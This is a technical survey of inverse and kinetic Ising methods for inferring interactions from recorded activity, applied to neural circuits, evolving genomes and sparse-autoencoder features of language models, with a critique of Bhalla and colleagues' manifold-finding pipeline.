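| Hidden unit | Pair interaction | Triple interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (any real value) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Step (0 or 1) | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| ReLU (zero or positive) | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Exponential (a count) | 2.95 | 5.07 |

Only the exponential unit has a triple interaction larger than the pair interaction. Its interaction of order $n$ is $(e^w-1)^n$, which grows with $n$ when $w$ exceeds $\ln2\approx0.69$.

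The same pattern held in random RBMs with many hidden units. When the weights were small, interactions shrank from each order to the next in nearly all the RBMs, whatever the type of hidden unit. As the weights became more variable, this remained true for most RBMs with step or ReLU units but not for those with exponential units. The paper concludes that data with strong higher-order interactions are hard for an RBM to learn unless its hidden units are exponential.

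An RBM with the usual step units is therefore biased towards estimating high-order terms as weak, in addition to any error from limited data. If its estimates for triples of sparse features are negligible, the cause could be the features or the choice of hidden unit. Training a second RBM with exponential units on the same data is an easy check. Where the two RBMs give different estimates for a triple, the text contains too few coincidences to determine which is right.

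## Does the method still work when the network is not at equilibrium?

The estimates so far treat a recording as a set of separate states and ignore their order. This is enough to describe how often each state occurs in any system whose statistics stay fixed, even if the system is not at equilibrium. But interpreting $J_{ij}$ as a force that two units exert equally on each other requires equilibrium, and a network whose signals travel one way is not at equilibrium.

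### Detailed balance and one-way connections

Let $W(s\to s')$ be the rate at which a network in state $s$ moves to state $s'$. The network satisfies detailed balance if, for every pair of states,

$$P(s)\,W(s\to s')=P(s')\,W(s'\to s).$$

At equilibrium, every transition is as frequent as its reverse, so the network goes around any loop of states equally often in both directions.

From here on, $J_{ij}$ is the influence of unit $j$ on unit $i$, which may differ from $J_{ji}$. The simulation in Boltzmann learning picks one unit $i$ at a time and switches it on with probability $1/(1+e^{-2H_i})$, where $H_i=h_i+\sum_jJ_{ij}s_j$. The rate of switching on divided by the rate of switching off is $e^{2H_i}$. If $J_{ij}=J_{ji}$, this is also the Ising probability of the state with unit $i$ on divided by that of the state with it off, so detailed balance holds.

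One-way connections can keep a network out of equilibrium, as a ring of three units shows. Zeng and Aurell's *Inverse Ising techniques to infer underlying mechanisms from data* gives this example, though the numbers here are for a coupling of 1. Unit 1 follows unit 2, unit 2 follows unit 3, and unit 3 follows unit 1. Suppose unit 1 differs from the other two. If unit 3 updates next, it copies unit 1 with probability 0.88, leaving unit 2 as the odd one out. If unit 2 updates next, it changes with probability only 0.12, because it already agrees with unit 3, and a change would make unit 3 the odd one out. The role of odd one out therefore passes from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 about 7.4 times as often as it passes the other way.

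An equilibrium fit to snapshots of this ring gives a coupling of 0.5 between every pair and matches the probabilities of all eight states exactly. A ring with symmetric couplings of 0.5 has the same eight probabilities, but in that ring the odd one out moves equally often in both directions. The two rings cannot be distinguished from unordered snapshots, however many are collected. Each fitted coupling is the average of the link's couplings in the two directions, 1 and 0. Fitted couplings are also approximately such averages in any network of weak couplings in which one unit updates at a time.

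### A drive that snapshots miss

When all units update at once, the equilibrium fit can do much worse than average the two directions. Let unit A be on or off at random at each step, and let it drive unit B one step later with strength 1:

$$P\big(s_B(t+1)\mid s_A(t)\big)\propto e^{\,s_B(t+1)\,s_A(t)}.$$

The correlation between A and the next state of B is $\tanh 1=0.76$. But by the time B has responded, A has moved to a new random state, so the correlation between A and B at the same moment is zero. All four joint states are equally common, so an equilibrium fit gives a coupling of zero, which reproduces the frequencies of the states but misses A's influence on B.

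If A changes slowly, its present state resembles the earlier state that drove B, so the equilibrium fit recovers part of the link. The fitted coupling is 0.40 when successive states of A have a correlation of 0.5, and 0.84 when the correlation is 0.9. It depends on how persistent A is, even though the strength of the drive stays the same.

The equilibrium fit still fails with symmetric connections when all units update together. For example, two units that each drive the other with strength 1 satisfy detailed balance, but their states at any one moment are uncorrelated. The table gives the equilibrium coupling in each case.

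| | All units update at once | One unit updates at a time |
|---|---|---|
| A drives B with strength 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| A and B drive each other with strength 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The force interpretation is therefore exact only in the bottom-right case, which has symmetric connections and one update at a time.

Fitting an equilibrium model to snapshots also produces couplings between units that don't interact. If A drives both B and C, the fit gives B and C a coupling of 0.66, as if A were an unrecorded shared cause. This happens even though A is recorded, because each snapshot contains A's current state rather than the earlier state that drove B and C.

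### Fitting directed couplings

The kinetic Ising model uses the order of the states. Each unit's next state depends on the current state of the whole network:

$$P\big(s_i(t+1)\mid s(t)\big)=\frac{e^{\,s_i(t+1)H_i(t)}}{2\cosh H_i(t)},\qquad H_i(t)=h_i+\sum_jJ_{ij}s_j(t).$$

Given $s(t)$, the units choose their next states independently, so the likelihood of the recording is a product of simple factors without a sum over $2^N$ states. The gradient for each coupling is

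$$\langle s_i(t+1)\,s_j(t)\rangle-\langle s_j(t)\tanh H_i(t)\rangle.$$

Setting it to zero makes the model's delayed correlations match those in the recording. In the example of A and B, this gives $\tanh J_{BA}=0.76$, so $J_{BA}=1$, which is the correct value. The whole fit is $N$ logistic regressions, each predicting one unit from the *previous* states of all the units. It takes about as much computation as pseudolikelihood, but it finds the exact maximum of the likelihood.

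Decelle and Zhang (2015) propose pruning as an alternative to the L1 penalty in *Inference of the sparse kinetic Ising model using the decimation method*. Their procedure fits all the couplings, sets a fraction of the weakest to zero, refits the rest, and repeats. On a strongly coupled grid of 49 units with 5,000 recorded steps, the relative error was 0.209 without a penalty, 0.079 with an L1 penalty followed by a refit, and 0.026 with pruning. They split the steps into ten runs from random starting states, because a single long run can get trapped in one part of the state space. A language-model researcher can similarly use many different documents.

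Time order makes mean-field estimates possible too. Write $\delta s_i=s_i-m_i$ for a unit's departure from its average, $C$ for the same-time covariances, and $D_{ij}=\langle\delta s_i(t+1)\,\delta s_j(t)\rangle$ for the delayed ones. To first order, a small change in the input to unit $i$ changes its average next state by $1-m_i^2$ times as much. Hence $D_{ij}=(1-m_i^2)\sum_kJ_{ik}C_{kj}$, and inverting $C$ gives

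$$J_{ij}=\frac{(D\,C^{-1})_{ij}}{1-m_i^2}.$$

In *Mean Field Theory For Non-Equilibrium Network Reconstruction* (2010), Roudi and Hertz derived estimates of this kind, with TAP corrections, for networks with constant or changing external fields. *Network inference using asynchronously updated kinetic Ising Model* (2010) extends them to units that update one at a time. For the drive from A to B, the formula gives 0.76 instead of 1. This is an underestimate, whereas naive mean-field overestimated the couplings in the static case.

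Unlike its static counterpart, kinetic mean-field theory has an exact solution for some strongly coupled networks. Mézard and Sakellariou derived it in *Exact mean field inference in asymmetric kinetic Ising systems* (2011) for large networks in which every pair of units has two independent random couplings, one in each direction. A unit's influence then does not systematically feed back to it, and its total input is close to Gaussian. Replacing $1-m_i^2$ with the average of $1-\tanh^2H_i$ over that Gaussian makes the formula exact. As the couplings get stronger, the TAP correction overshoots, while this version remains correct. However, this version requires each unit to have many inputs of similar size. Unit B has only one input, so logistic regression is the better choice there.

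All these methods assume that the recorded on/off states are the ones that interact. With biological neurons, short time bins leave most states off and long ones merge separate events. A neuron also cannot fire again immediately after a spike, and a fit may wrongly attribute this pause to other neurons. Ghio and Saad (2026), in *Latent kinetic Ising models of neural spike trains*, instead give each neuron a hidden on/off state and use a kinetic Ising model for the interactions between these hidden states. A neuron fires at a high rate when its hidden state is on and at a low rate when it is off, and its rate drops to zero just after a spike.

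To infer the hidden states, the method compares how probable the observed spikes are if the neuron is on and if it is off. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities acts as an extra field on the neuron. The method alternates between estimating the hidden states and updating the couplings. On spikes from a simulated network with a different firing mechanism, it recovered the sparse connections and correctly classified every neuron as excitatory or inhibitory. The same design could suit sparse-autoencoder features, with activation strengths in place of spikes. A weak activation would then be weak evidence that the feature is on, instead of counting as much as a strong one.

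### When equilibrium methods still work

Zeng and Aurell compared equilibrium and kinetic mean-field fits on simulated networks of 20 units with weak random couplings and a very long recording. With symmetric couplings, the two fits did equally well once the kinetic estimates for the two directions were averaged. When the couplings in the two directions were independent, the kinetic fit was much better. Even then, if the equilibrium fit returns the average of the two directions, its couplings should still have a correlation of about 0.7 with the directed ones.

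Zeng and Aurell also discuss populations evolving under mutation, natural selection and recombination, which is the mixing of parents' genes. Here the units are positions in the genome. Biologists usually have genomes from only one moment, so they can't fit a kinetic model, which needs a time series. Evolution does not satisfy detailed balance, but Zeng and Aurell find that for some relative strengths of the three processes, the distribution of genomes is still close to an Ising model and inverse Ising methods work. The methods fail for other relative strengths. Population genetics theory suggests that frequent recombination helps because it keeps breaking up combinations of genes, leaving only weak correlations between pairs of positions.

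Even in the favourable range, an inferred coupling is not a parameter of the mechanism. Zeng and Aurell stress that converting the couplings into the effects of gene pairs on fitness requires non-trivial theory. Nobody has such a theory for the features of a language model.

Zeng and Aurell also give a cautionary example, in which particles on a line hop at random to empty neighbouring sites, and enter and leave at the two ends. The hopping rule involves only neighbouring pairs, but the resulting distribution contains interactions of every order. A pairwise fit would miss the higher-order interactions and be a poor guide to the hopping rule. They conclude that couplings inferred from non-equilibrium data *may* be completely unrelated to the mechanism.

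Inverse Ising methods have nevertheless had their best-known success with proteins, whose sequences are products of evolution. Researchers take roughly the 100 largest couplings and check whether the corresponding positions touch in the folded protein, so only the top of the ranking has to be right. When a time series is available, Zeng and Aurell recommend using it even if detailed balance holds, because inference from it is easier.

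### False links when every cell is recorded

Kinetic models allow for directed links, but they can still infer links that do not exist. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, showed that this happens even with unlimited data from every cell in a circuit. They simulated neurons arranged in a ring. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), every neuron had the same Mexican-hat-shaped pattern of weights to the others, and one number scaled all the weights. Increasing this number moved the network from a weakly connected regime, like that of a sensory circuit, to a strongly connected one that can hold a memory.

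With strong weights, such a ring settles into regularly spaced bumps of activity. Neurons in different bumps are active together even though they are not connected, and a wide range of inference methods inferred connections between them. A correct model of the neurons would explain these correlations by the connections that exist. But if the model gets a neuron's response to its inputs slightly wrong, part of the inputs' effect remains unexplained, and any neuron correlated with those inputs helps to predict that part. More data cannot remove the resulting false connection, because the connection improves the model's predictions.

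The weights in such a ring depend only on distance, so they are the same in both directions, and one-way connections do not cause this error. Das and Fiete's remedy is still to record "far out of equilibrium", meaning away from the activity pattern that the circuit settles into. A simple signal suppresses the activity, and the researcher records what follows before the usual pattern and its correlations return. According to Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020), this avoids having to control and track many cells individually. Das and Fiete suggest that with enough such data, even simple correlations could give better estimates of the wiring than sophisticated methods applied to settled activity.

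A more flexible model is another option. In *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses*, Yoon (2025) simulated a fully recorded ring of 100 neurons for eight minutes, in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. A generalised linear model, which like the kinetic Ising model predicts each neuron from a weighted sum of recent activity, inferred false links between bumps and had an error of 0.244. A graph neural network, which learns how neurons respond as well as which ones are connected, reduced the error to 0.061 and predicted the spikes better. However, it assumed symmetric weights, which this ring has but most circuits would not.

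Other simulations suggest that the outcome depends on how active and how strongly connected the network is. In the simulations of *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* (2026), inferred connection strengths correlated with the true ones at 0.86 for excitatory connections and 0.99 for inhibitory ones. *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) simulated cultured neurons and recovered their wiring best at an intermediate level of activity, which depended on how the network was organised. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* found that when unrecorded influences persist over time, errors are larger in more strongly coupled systems, and that favouring sparse couplings can reduce these errors.

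### Layers as time steps

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, computes its layers in order, so the layers can be treated as time steps. The kinetic method then uses a set of regressions to predict each unit from units in earlier layers. Each piece of text provides one run through the network. The couplings differ from one step to the next, unlike in a brain, because each layer has its own weights.

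Token positions are a poor time axis for units within one layer, although they look more natural. Each layer receives only the outputs of earlier layers, at the current and preceding tokens, so a delayed coupling between two units in the same layer would reflect shared input.

The direction of the regression matters whenever a fit includes several layers. Let A and B be independent units in an early layer, each on half the time, and let both drive unit C in a later layer with strength 1. Their joint distribution is

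$$P(s_A,s_B,s_C)=\frac14\cdot\frac{e^{\,s_C(s_A+s_B)}}{2\cosh(s_A+s_B)}.$$

This is exactly an Ising model. The numerator gives the two real couplings of 1, but the denominator is larger when A and B agree, which adds a coupling of $-\tfrac12\ln\cosh2=-0.66$ between them. An ordinary fit to all three units therefore finds a negative coupling between A and B, although they are independent, because once C is known to be on, B is more likely to be on if A is off. A directed regression predicts C from A and B and never conditions on C, so it finds only the two real couplings.

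Directed regressions are still open to Das and Fiete's objection, because on/off states simplify the activations that the next layer receives. Suppose a neuron is on when $x_1+z$ is positive, where $x_1$ is an earlier activation and $z$ is unrelated input of the same variance. A second activation, $x_2$, has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$ but has zero weight in the neuron's input. If all three variables are Gaussian and the researcher splits $x_1$ and $x_2$ at zero, the regression gives couplings of 0.46 for $x_1$ and 0.17 for $x_2$, even with unlimited data. The state of $x_2$ helps predict the neuron's state because it carries information about the size of $x_1$, which the split discarded.

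Using the continuous values as predictors sets the false coupling to zero in this example. But if the regression includes every input to a noise-free neuron, separation occurs again. The couplings then go to infinity in proportion to the weights, so the useful quantities are their ratios.

In a transformer, every head and neuron adds its output to the residual stream, a running vector that all later ones read. A unit can therefore influence another many layers later without acting through the layers between. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports a median distance of five layers between linked heads in its map of GPT-2's weights. A regression on the preceding layer alone would miss most of those links, so the predictors should include units from all earlier layers.

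Attention heads also complicate the inference because they move information between tokens. An induction head, for example, uses information that an earlier head has written at a previous token. A regression that compares the two heads at the same token would miss this link, so the predictors need to include the earlier head's state at the token where that head acts.

Das and Fiete's remedy is easier to apply to a language model than to a brain. A researcher can feed the model random tokens, or switch off random sets of units in each run, so that units that usually vary together vary separately. Correlations from ordinary text would then create fewer false links, but the couplings would describe the network under unusual conditions, where it may behave differently.

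### Checking couplings against the weights

In an artificial network, researchers can compare fitted couplings with the weights, which recent maps turn into scores for pairs of components. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* scores how well one component's output matches what another reads:

$$C=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert W\rVert}.$$

The first component writes to the residual stream through the matrix $W$, the second reads from it through the matrix $R$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score $C$ lies between 0 and 1, and for two neurons it is the absolute value of the cosine between a write direction and a read direction. If the directions were random, $C^2$ would average one divided by the number of entries in the residual vector, so $C$ would typically be around 0.04 in the smallest GPT-2. The paper calls $C$ a "coupling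 coefficient", but unlike $J$ it is computed from the weights alone and has no sign.

A comparison could start with GPT-2's 144 heads, which form 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head. The earlier head can influence the later one through its queries, keys or values, which makes 28,512 possible channels. The map selects 1,051 of them as unusually strong. The researcher would fit a directed regression for every head and take, say, the 100 pairs with the largest couplings, as in the protein work. By chance, between 4 and 11 of those pairs would have a selected channel, depending on how many channels share a pair. Plain correlations between the heads should be tested the same way, since the regressions are worth running only if they do better.

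Recovering the strongest link into GPT-2's induction heads would be a good single test of a method. One head in layer 4 scores highest, for every induction head, on the measure of how an earlier head's output affects what a later head finds. It also attends to the preceding token, as the standard account of induction requires. A method that cannot recover this link when given the right token positions is unlikely to find unknown ones.

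Sparse-autoencoder features can have weight scores too. A feature's encoder direction determines what activates it, and its decoder direction is what it adds to the residual stream. The direct influence of one feature on another in a later layer is therefore roughly the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction. Much of the residual stream passes through a layer unchanged, so the largest scores may belong to pairs of features that represent the same thing, for which a high coupling would be correct but uninteresting.

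In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) similarly use encoder and decoder directions to read from the weights which tokens a feature recognises or promotes, and how it affects attention in the next layer. They tested their predictions about promoted tokens by switching features off in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In 88–100% of comparisons, removing a feature changed the score of its predicted token more than removing another feature of matched size did. Weights can therefore predict at least some effects of individual features. Liu and Deng did not fit couplings, and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* leaves a map between features to future work.

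As of December 2026, no published work appears to compare fitted Ising couplings with the weights of a trained transformer. The nearest result, from *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses plain correlations. The paper counts a pair of neurons as wired if its score is at least 0.5. On ordinary text, wired pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs. Activity therefore carries information about the wiring, but these figures do not show whether conditioning on other units would recover more of it. *Functional connectomes of neural networks* (2024) also builds networks from correlations between artificial neurons, without fitting couplings.

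The couplings could disagree with the weights and still be correct. The weights show which channels the network could use, while a recording reflects the channels it does use on a particular set of texts. On those texts, a strong channel may be idle while a weak one carries a large signal. A network with random weights would be a useful control. Its heads have scores close to chance but still respond to the same text, so couplings fitted to this network would show how much structure can appear without learned connections.

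## Do couplings between sparse-autoencoder features recover real structure?

Bhalla and colleagues fitted couplings to sparse-autoencoder features to find the features that together represent one concept. They first showed that such concepts exist. They gave 150 sentences that differed only in the outdoor temperature to Llama 3.1-8B, recorded the activation on the last token at layer 19, and plotted the directions in which the activations varied most. The temperatures lay in order along a path. Days of the week formed a loop, and years formed a helix. When they pushed an activation along one of these paths in small steps, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot" changed smoothly. The paths therefore affect what the model writes, and this evidence does not depend on any Ising fit. The fit must still be tested on whether it can find such paths when nobody supplies the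 sentences.

A path or surface of this kind is called a manifold. A single SAE feature is one fixed direction, so it cannot follow a manifold. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post from Goodfire, the company behind the study, describes a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" that fires at one end of the temperature path and a feature for extreme heat that fires at the other. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some features that responded to the last digit, and so fired every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Each label is reasonable, but someone reading the labels one at a time would not learn that the model has a continuous scale.

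### From firing patterns to groups

The method has four steps:

1. Record which features are on for each input.
2. Fit an Ising model by penalised pseudolikelihood.
3. Divide the features into groups with strong couplings inside them.
4. Keep the groups whose activations vary in only a few dimensions.

The third step uses the Louvain algorithm, which looks for the division with the highest modularity,

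$$Q=\frac{1}{2W}\sum_{i,j}\Big[|J_{ij}|-\frac{k_ik_j}{2W}\Big]\delta_{ij},\qquad k_i=\sum_j|J_{ij}|,\quad 2W=\sum_ik_i,$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if features $i$ and $j$ are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term is the coupling one would expect from the two features' overall connectedness. Bhalla and colleagues use the size of $J_{ij}$ and ignore its sign, because the features of one concept may either fire together or avoid each other.

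Louvain puts every feature in exactly one group. This is awkward for a feature that responds to the last digit of a year, since it could plausibly belong in groups for ages and prices too. The algorithm also finds groups in random networks, so the method relies heavily on its fourth step, in which the researchers apply principal component analysis to the group's activations and look for a sharp drop in explained variance after the first few components. This check is weak for small groups, since three features can never vary in more than three dimensions. A set of features that all rise and fall with one topic would also pass.

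### What the signs are supposed to mean

Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways in which features can cover a manifold, and predict a pattern of couplings for each.

| | As the concept's value changes | Couplings | Features in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same few features stay on and only their strengths change | Mostly positive | About as many as the dimensions the manifold needs |
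| Shattering | One feature hands over to the next | Mostly negative | Many more |
| Dilution | Overlapping sets of features take turns | Mixed | Many more |

The average sign of all couplings in the group measures the pattern. In a small group, an average above some threshold $\tau$ indicates capture. In a large group, an average below $-\tau$ indicates shattering, and one between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ indicates dilution. A large group with mostly positive couplings fits none of these definitions.

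Such groups may well be common, because the sign of a coupling depends on how often the concept comes up. In an invented example, one feature fires for cold and another for heat. Among tokens that concern temperature, only the cold feature is on in 47.5% of cases, only the heat feature in 47.5%, and both in 5%. On all other tokens both are off. If a share $\pi$ of the tokens concerns temperature, the coupling between the two features is

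$$J=\frac14\ln\frac{0.05\,\pi\,(1-\pi)}{(0.475\,\pi)^2}=\frac14\ln\Big[0.222\,\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\Big].$$

This coupling is $-0.38$ if half the tokens concern temperature and $+0.77$ if 1% do, and it changes sign at about 18%. In ordinary text, two features that nearly always exclude each other within their concept would therefore have a positive coupling, because both are off nearly everywhere else. The coupling would become strongly negative if the fit also included a feature that marked all temperature-related text.

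Bhalla and colleagues' prediction for capture, that every feature in the group fires on every input from the manifold, has a separate problem. SAE activations cannot be negative, so two features can only represent points in the wedge between their directions. Covering a circle around the origin takes at least three features, but no point on the circle needs more than two. Even the most compact cover of a circle therefore has different features active on different parts of it.

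These objections concern the interpretation of the signs. They do less damage to the grouping, which ignores signs.

### A test with known shapes

To test the grouping, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known manifolds: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments. Each manifold had its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every sample was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus very little noise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 features on two million samples and fitted the couplings.

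The coupling matrix had clean blocks that matched the known shapes when about 8 to 16 features were active per sample. With fewer active features, the same features served several shapes and the blocks were weak. With more, the blocks broke into fragments. The 8 to 16 range makes sense because the shapes need 2.6 dimensions each on average, so four of them need about ten. The researchers could reconstruct all eight types of shape from the groups of features. The paper plots the match between blocks and shapes but gives no numerical score for it.

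This is good evidence that the pipeline can work, but the test leaves out the main difficulty, which is that some concepts, such as snow and skiing, often occur together in text. The shapes in each artificial sample were drawn at random, so no two shapes tended to occur together. Simply counting how often features fired together might have recovered the same blocks.

The artificial space also had enough dimensions to represent every shape separately. If a line segment needs one dimension, the 48 shapes need 126 in total, and 128 were available. By the paper's own definition, superposition begins only when the total needed exceeds the number available. The random subspaces still overlapped, but probably far less than those in a language model. Because TopK fixes the number of active features, the data cannot determine the sign of any single coupling, so this test is stronger evidence for the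 grouping than for the three sign patterns.

### The test on Llama

For the real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on 500 million tokens from the text dataset The Pile. They first tested whether a few features could reconstruct each known manifold. Reconstruction kept improving as features were added, well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold needed, and then levelled off. They conclude that current autoencoders are in the dilution regime.

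They then compared five measures of similarity between features:

- the cosine of the angle between decoder directions;
- conditional co-activation, meaning how often one feature is on when the other is;
- the correlation between activation strengths;
- pointwise mutual information, which compares joint firings with the number expected by chance;
- Ising couplings.

The test used the top three features for each of three concepts: colours, days and temperature. A good measure should give high values between features of the same concept and low values between features of different concepts. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation showed this pattern most clearly, while decoder cosines and activation correlations failed to show it.

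Nine features make only 36 pairs, and nine of those pairs are within a concept. The researchers also chose features they already knew to be relevant, from three largely unrelated concepts. The result supports caution about relying on decoder directions, but it gives no reason to prefer an Ising fit to conditional co-activation, which takes one division per pair. A more useful comparison would include concepts that often appear in the same text, such as temperature and months, where conditioning on other features should help.

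The full pipeline, run on a BatchTopK autoencoder with 32,768 features, found separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias, all of which the researchers had already studied with labelled examples. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, whose features encode "epistemic uncertainty", the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. A language model could plausibly track this on a scale, but passages about measurement error also share a vocabulary and a setting, so the features could belong to a topic instead. Bhalla and colleagues report steering experiments for temperature, age, years, colours and days, but not for this group. The obvious next experiment would be to move an activation along the supposed scale and check whether the model's wording becomes more or less certain.

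They do not state how many features or tokens they used in the Llama fit. Storing all 537 million couplings of the dictionary would take roughly two gigabytes of memory, so a full fit is possible. Its usefulness would depend on the amount of text, because two independent features of average frequency fire together about 1,900 times in the 500 million tokens used for training, but only a few times in a million tokens. Fitting a subset of features would make estimation easier, but each omitted feature could then be an unobserved common cause of activity in the others.

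Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery "possible but unreliable" and a workaround, because features that respond to several things obscure which features fire together. Goodfire reports clear success in finding manifolds, but does not consider regrouping SAE features the most efficient approach.

### Are indirect correlations removed "by construction"?

The argument for an Ising fit over simple counting rests largely on Bhalla and colleagues' claim that the model removes indirect correlations "by construction", because each coupling is estimated with the other features held fixed. This is true if the fit includes every variable that links the features, the true distribution has only pairwise couplings, and every combination of on and off features can occur. SAE features are unlikely to meet any of these conditions.

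The text's topic is the clearest missing variable. In their appendix, Bhalla and colleagues give topic as an example of something that can make two features correlate without a direct link. Their remedy is to condition on the other features, but topic is not one of those features, and probably no single feature could stand in for it. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies autoencoders whose features can stay active over many tokens. In 512 held-out documents from The Pile, features on the same topic activated together and followed the topic as a group, so information about the topic was spread over many features. Conditioning on them would remove only part of the topic's influence, so Louvain would tend to group a topic's features together.

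The second condition conflicts with the geometry the method is meant to find. If exactly one of seven weekday features is on whenever a text names a day, the rule involves all seven features at once, and finite pairwise couplings can only approximate it.

Perfect shattering also breaks the third condition, because if two features never fire together, every state in which both fire has zero probability. The penalty then determines how negative their coupling is.

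### How an encoder can couple independent features

Bhalla and colleagues limit their claim to correlations "induced by superposition". These are hard to remove by conditioning on other features, because an encoder can create a dependence between two features without involving a third.

Take features A and B, whose decoder directions have a cosine of 0.3. Each is truly present in 1% of tokens, independently of the other, with a strength $z$ spread evenly between 0 and 2. Suppose the encoder projects the activation onto both directions:

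$$a=z_A+0.3\,z_B,\qquad b=z_B+0.3\,z_A,$$

and switches a feature on when its projection exceeds 0.5. If only A is present, B's projection is $0.3\,z_A$, so B also switches on whenever $z_A$ exceeds 1.67, which happens in one case out of six. The two features are truly present together in one token out of 10,000, but the encoder switches both on in about 34. The coupling between the recorded states is 1.15, although the features themselves are independent. With a cosine of $-0.3$, it would be $-0.17$.

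Holding the rest of the dictionary fixed leaves this coupling in place, because it comes from the strength of A, which binarisation discards.

Real encoders can learn directions and thresholds that reduce the interference, but only up to a limit. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, explain this limit with an example in which rain or a sprinkler could have wet the grass. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely. An encoder should likewise lower its estimate for one feature when a competing feature accounts for the same part of the activation. Vafaii and colleagues proved that an encoder with one fixed projection per feature cannot make this correction exactly for a feature whose direction is neither parallel nor perpendicular to another's. Their proof assumes independent on/off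 features and Gaussian noise. It covers BatchTopK with a fixed threshold, but not TopK, where each feature competes with all the others. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had already proved a related result about the gap between such encoders' output and the best sparse code.

A better encoder may not remove every false coupling, because some may come from the SAE's dictionary, the set of feature directions it has learned. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best sparse code of each input. The search recovered the features almost perfectly when it used the true directions, but it did not help with the directions an SAE had learned, because many of them pointed the wrong way.

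Training can also reverse the sign of a real relationship. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes how an autoencoder can handle a feature that implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". It can activate one fewer feature by building "starts with S" into the feature for "short" and leaving the general feature off. The specific property never occurs in the data without the general one, so their coupling should be plus infinity. After complete absorption, the two learned features never fire together, so the inferred coupling is minus infinity.

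A limit on the number of active features also pushes couplings toward negative values, even when the limit is loose. In *ISBC*, Iacus and Qi (2026) compressed news articles into 16 on/off units and trained the code so that about six were on for each article. Of the 120 pairs, 77 had negative correlations. They warn that the activity limit can produce such correlations even when the units' meanings are not opposed.

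### What simpler methods find

Several researchers have grouped SAE features without an Ising model, and their results are the baseline that a coupling-based method has to beat. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) passed 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b and counted how often each pair among 16,000 features fired within the same 256 tokens. They turned these counts into similarity scores in five different ways and used each score to group the features. The phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables, gave the groups that best matched the features' decoder directions, and the match was far better than chance.

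Li and colleagues' result need not contradict the failure of decoder cosines in Bhalla and colleagues' test, because the scale was different. Li and colleagues used two groups, which separated code and mathematics from English prose. Decoder directions can reflect such broad areas without showing which features belong to the days of the week. Li and colleagues also show how strongly topic shapes which features fire together, at least over stretches of 256 tokens.

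Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often pairs of sparse-autoencoder features fired on the same token in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b. They scored each pair by dividing the number of tokens on which both features fired by the number on which at least one did, then removed weak links until no group had more than 200 features. Most features ended up alone. One of the remaining groups represented the days of the week. In another, features for "some of" and "all of" fired together on phrases such as "many of", with strengths that varied with the quantity the phrase expressed. Simple counting can therefore find ordered scales of the kind Bhalla and colleagues are looking for. The groups became smaller and fewer as the autoencoders got larger, and most features in them still made sense individually.

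The closest parallel to the Ising fit is *Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs*, which describes a penalised linear regression of each feature's strength on the strengths of others. It covered 131,000 features of Gemma 2 27B, after a first step that kept only the most correlated candidates for each feature. The author repeated the fit on 30 random samples of text and on shuffled versions of each. In the real samples, 204,609 links appeared at least once, compared with 196,273 expected from the shuffled data, so almost all the links that appeared in only one sample were noise. Of the 57,047 that appeared at least twice, about 2,000 were expected by chance. Only 302 of the 8.6 billion possible pairs were linked in all 30 samples. Many of these links joined near-duplicate features, and most of the rest concerned grammar, such as possessive pronouns or forms of "to be".

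Each sample contained only 200 activations per feature, so more text would probably have produced more stable links. Still, the experiment shows that many inferred links can disappear when someone repeats the fit. Bhalla and colleagues report no resampling or shuffled control for their couplings.

None of these methods measures whether two features combine to mean something new. In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders that can add a term to the reconstruction when two or three features are on together, as when "star" and "coffee" make "Starbucks". The weights of these terms had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the features fired together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary SAE features. A strong Ising coupling is therefore poor evidence of this kind of interaction, unless conditioning on other features makes the couplings correlate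 with it much more strongly than firing together does.

### Work since April 2026

Later work has supported the diagnosis of fragmented concepts more than the Ising remedy. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, describe the same problem in vision models, where different features respond to different patches of a single object. They changed the training so that neighbouring patches tend to share features, which improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 artificial settings. (One of their co-authors, Thomas Fel, also co-led the study by Bhalla and colleagues.)

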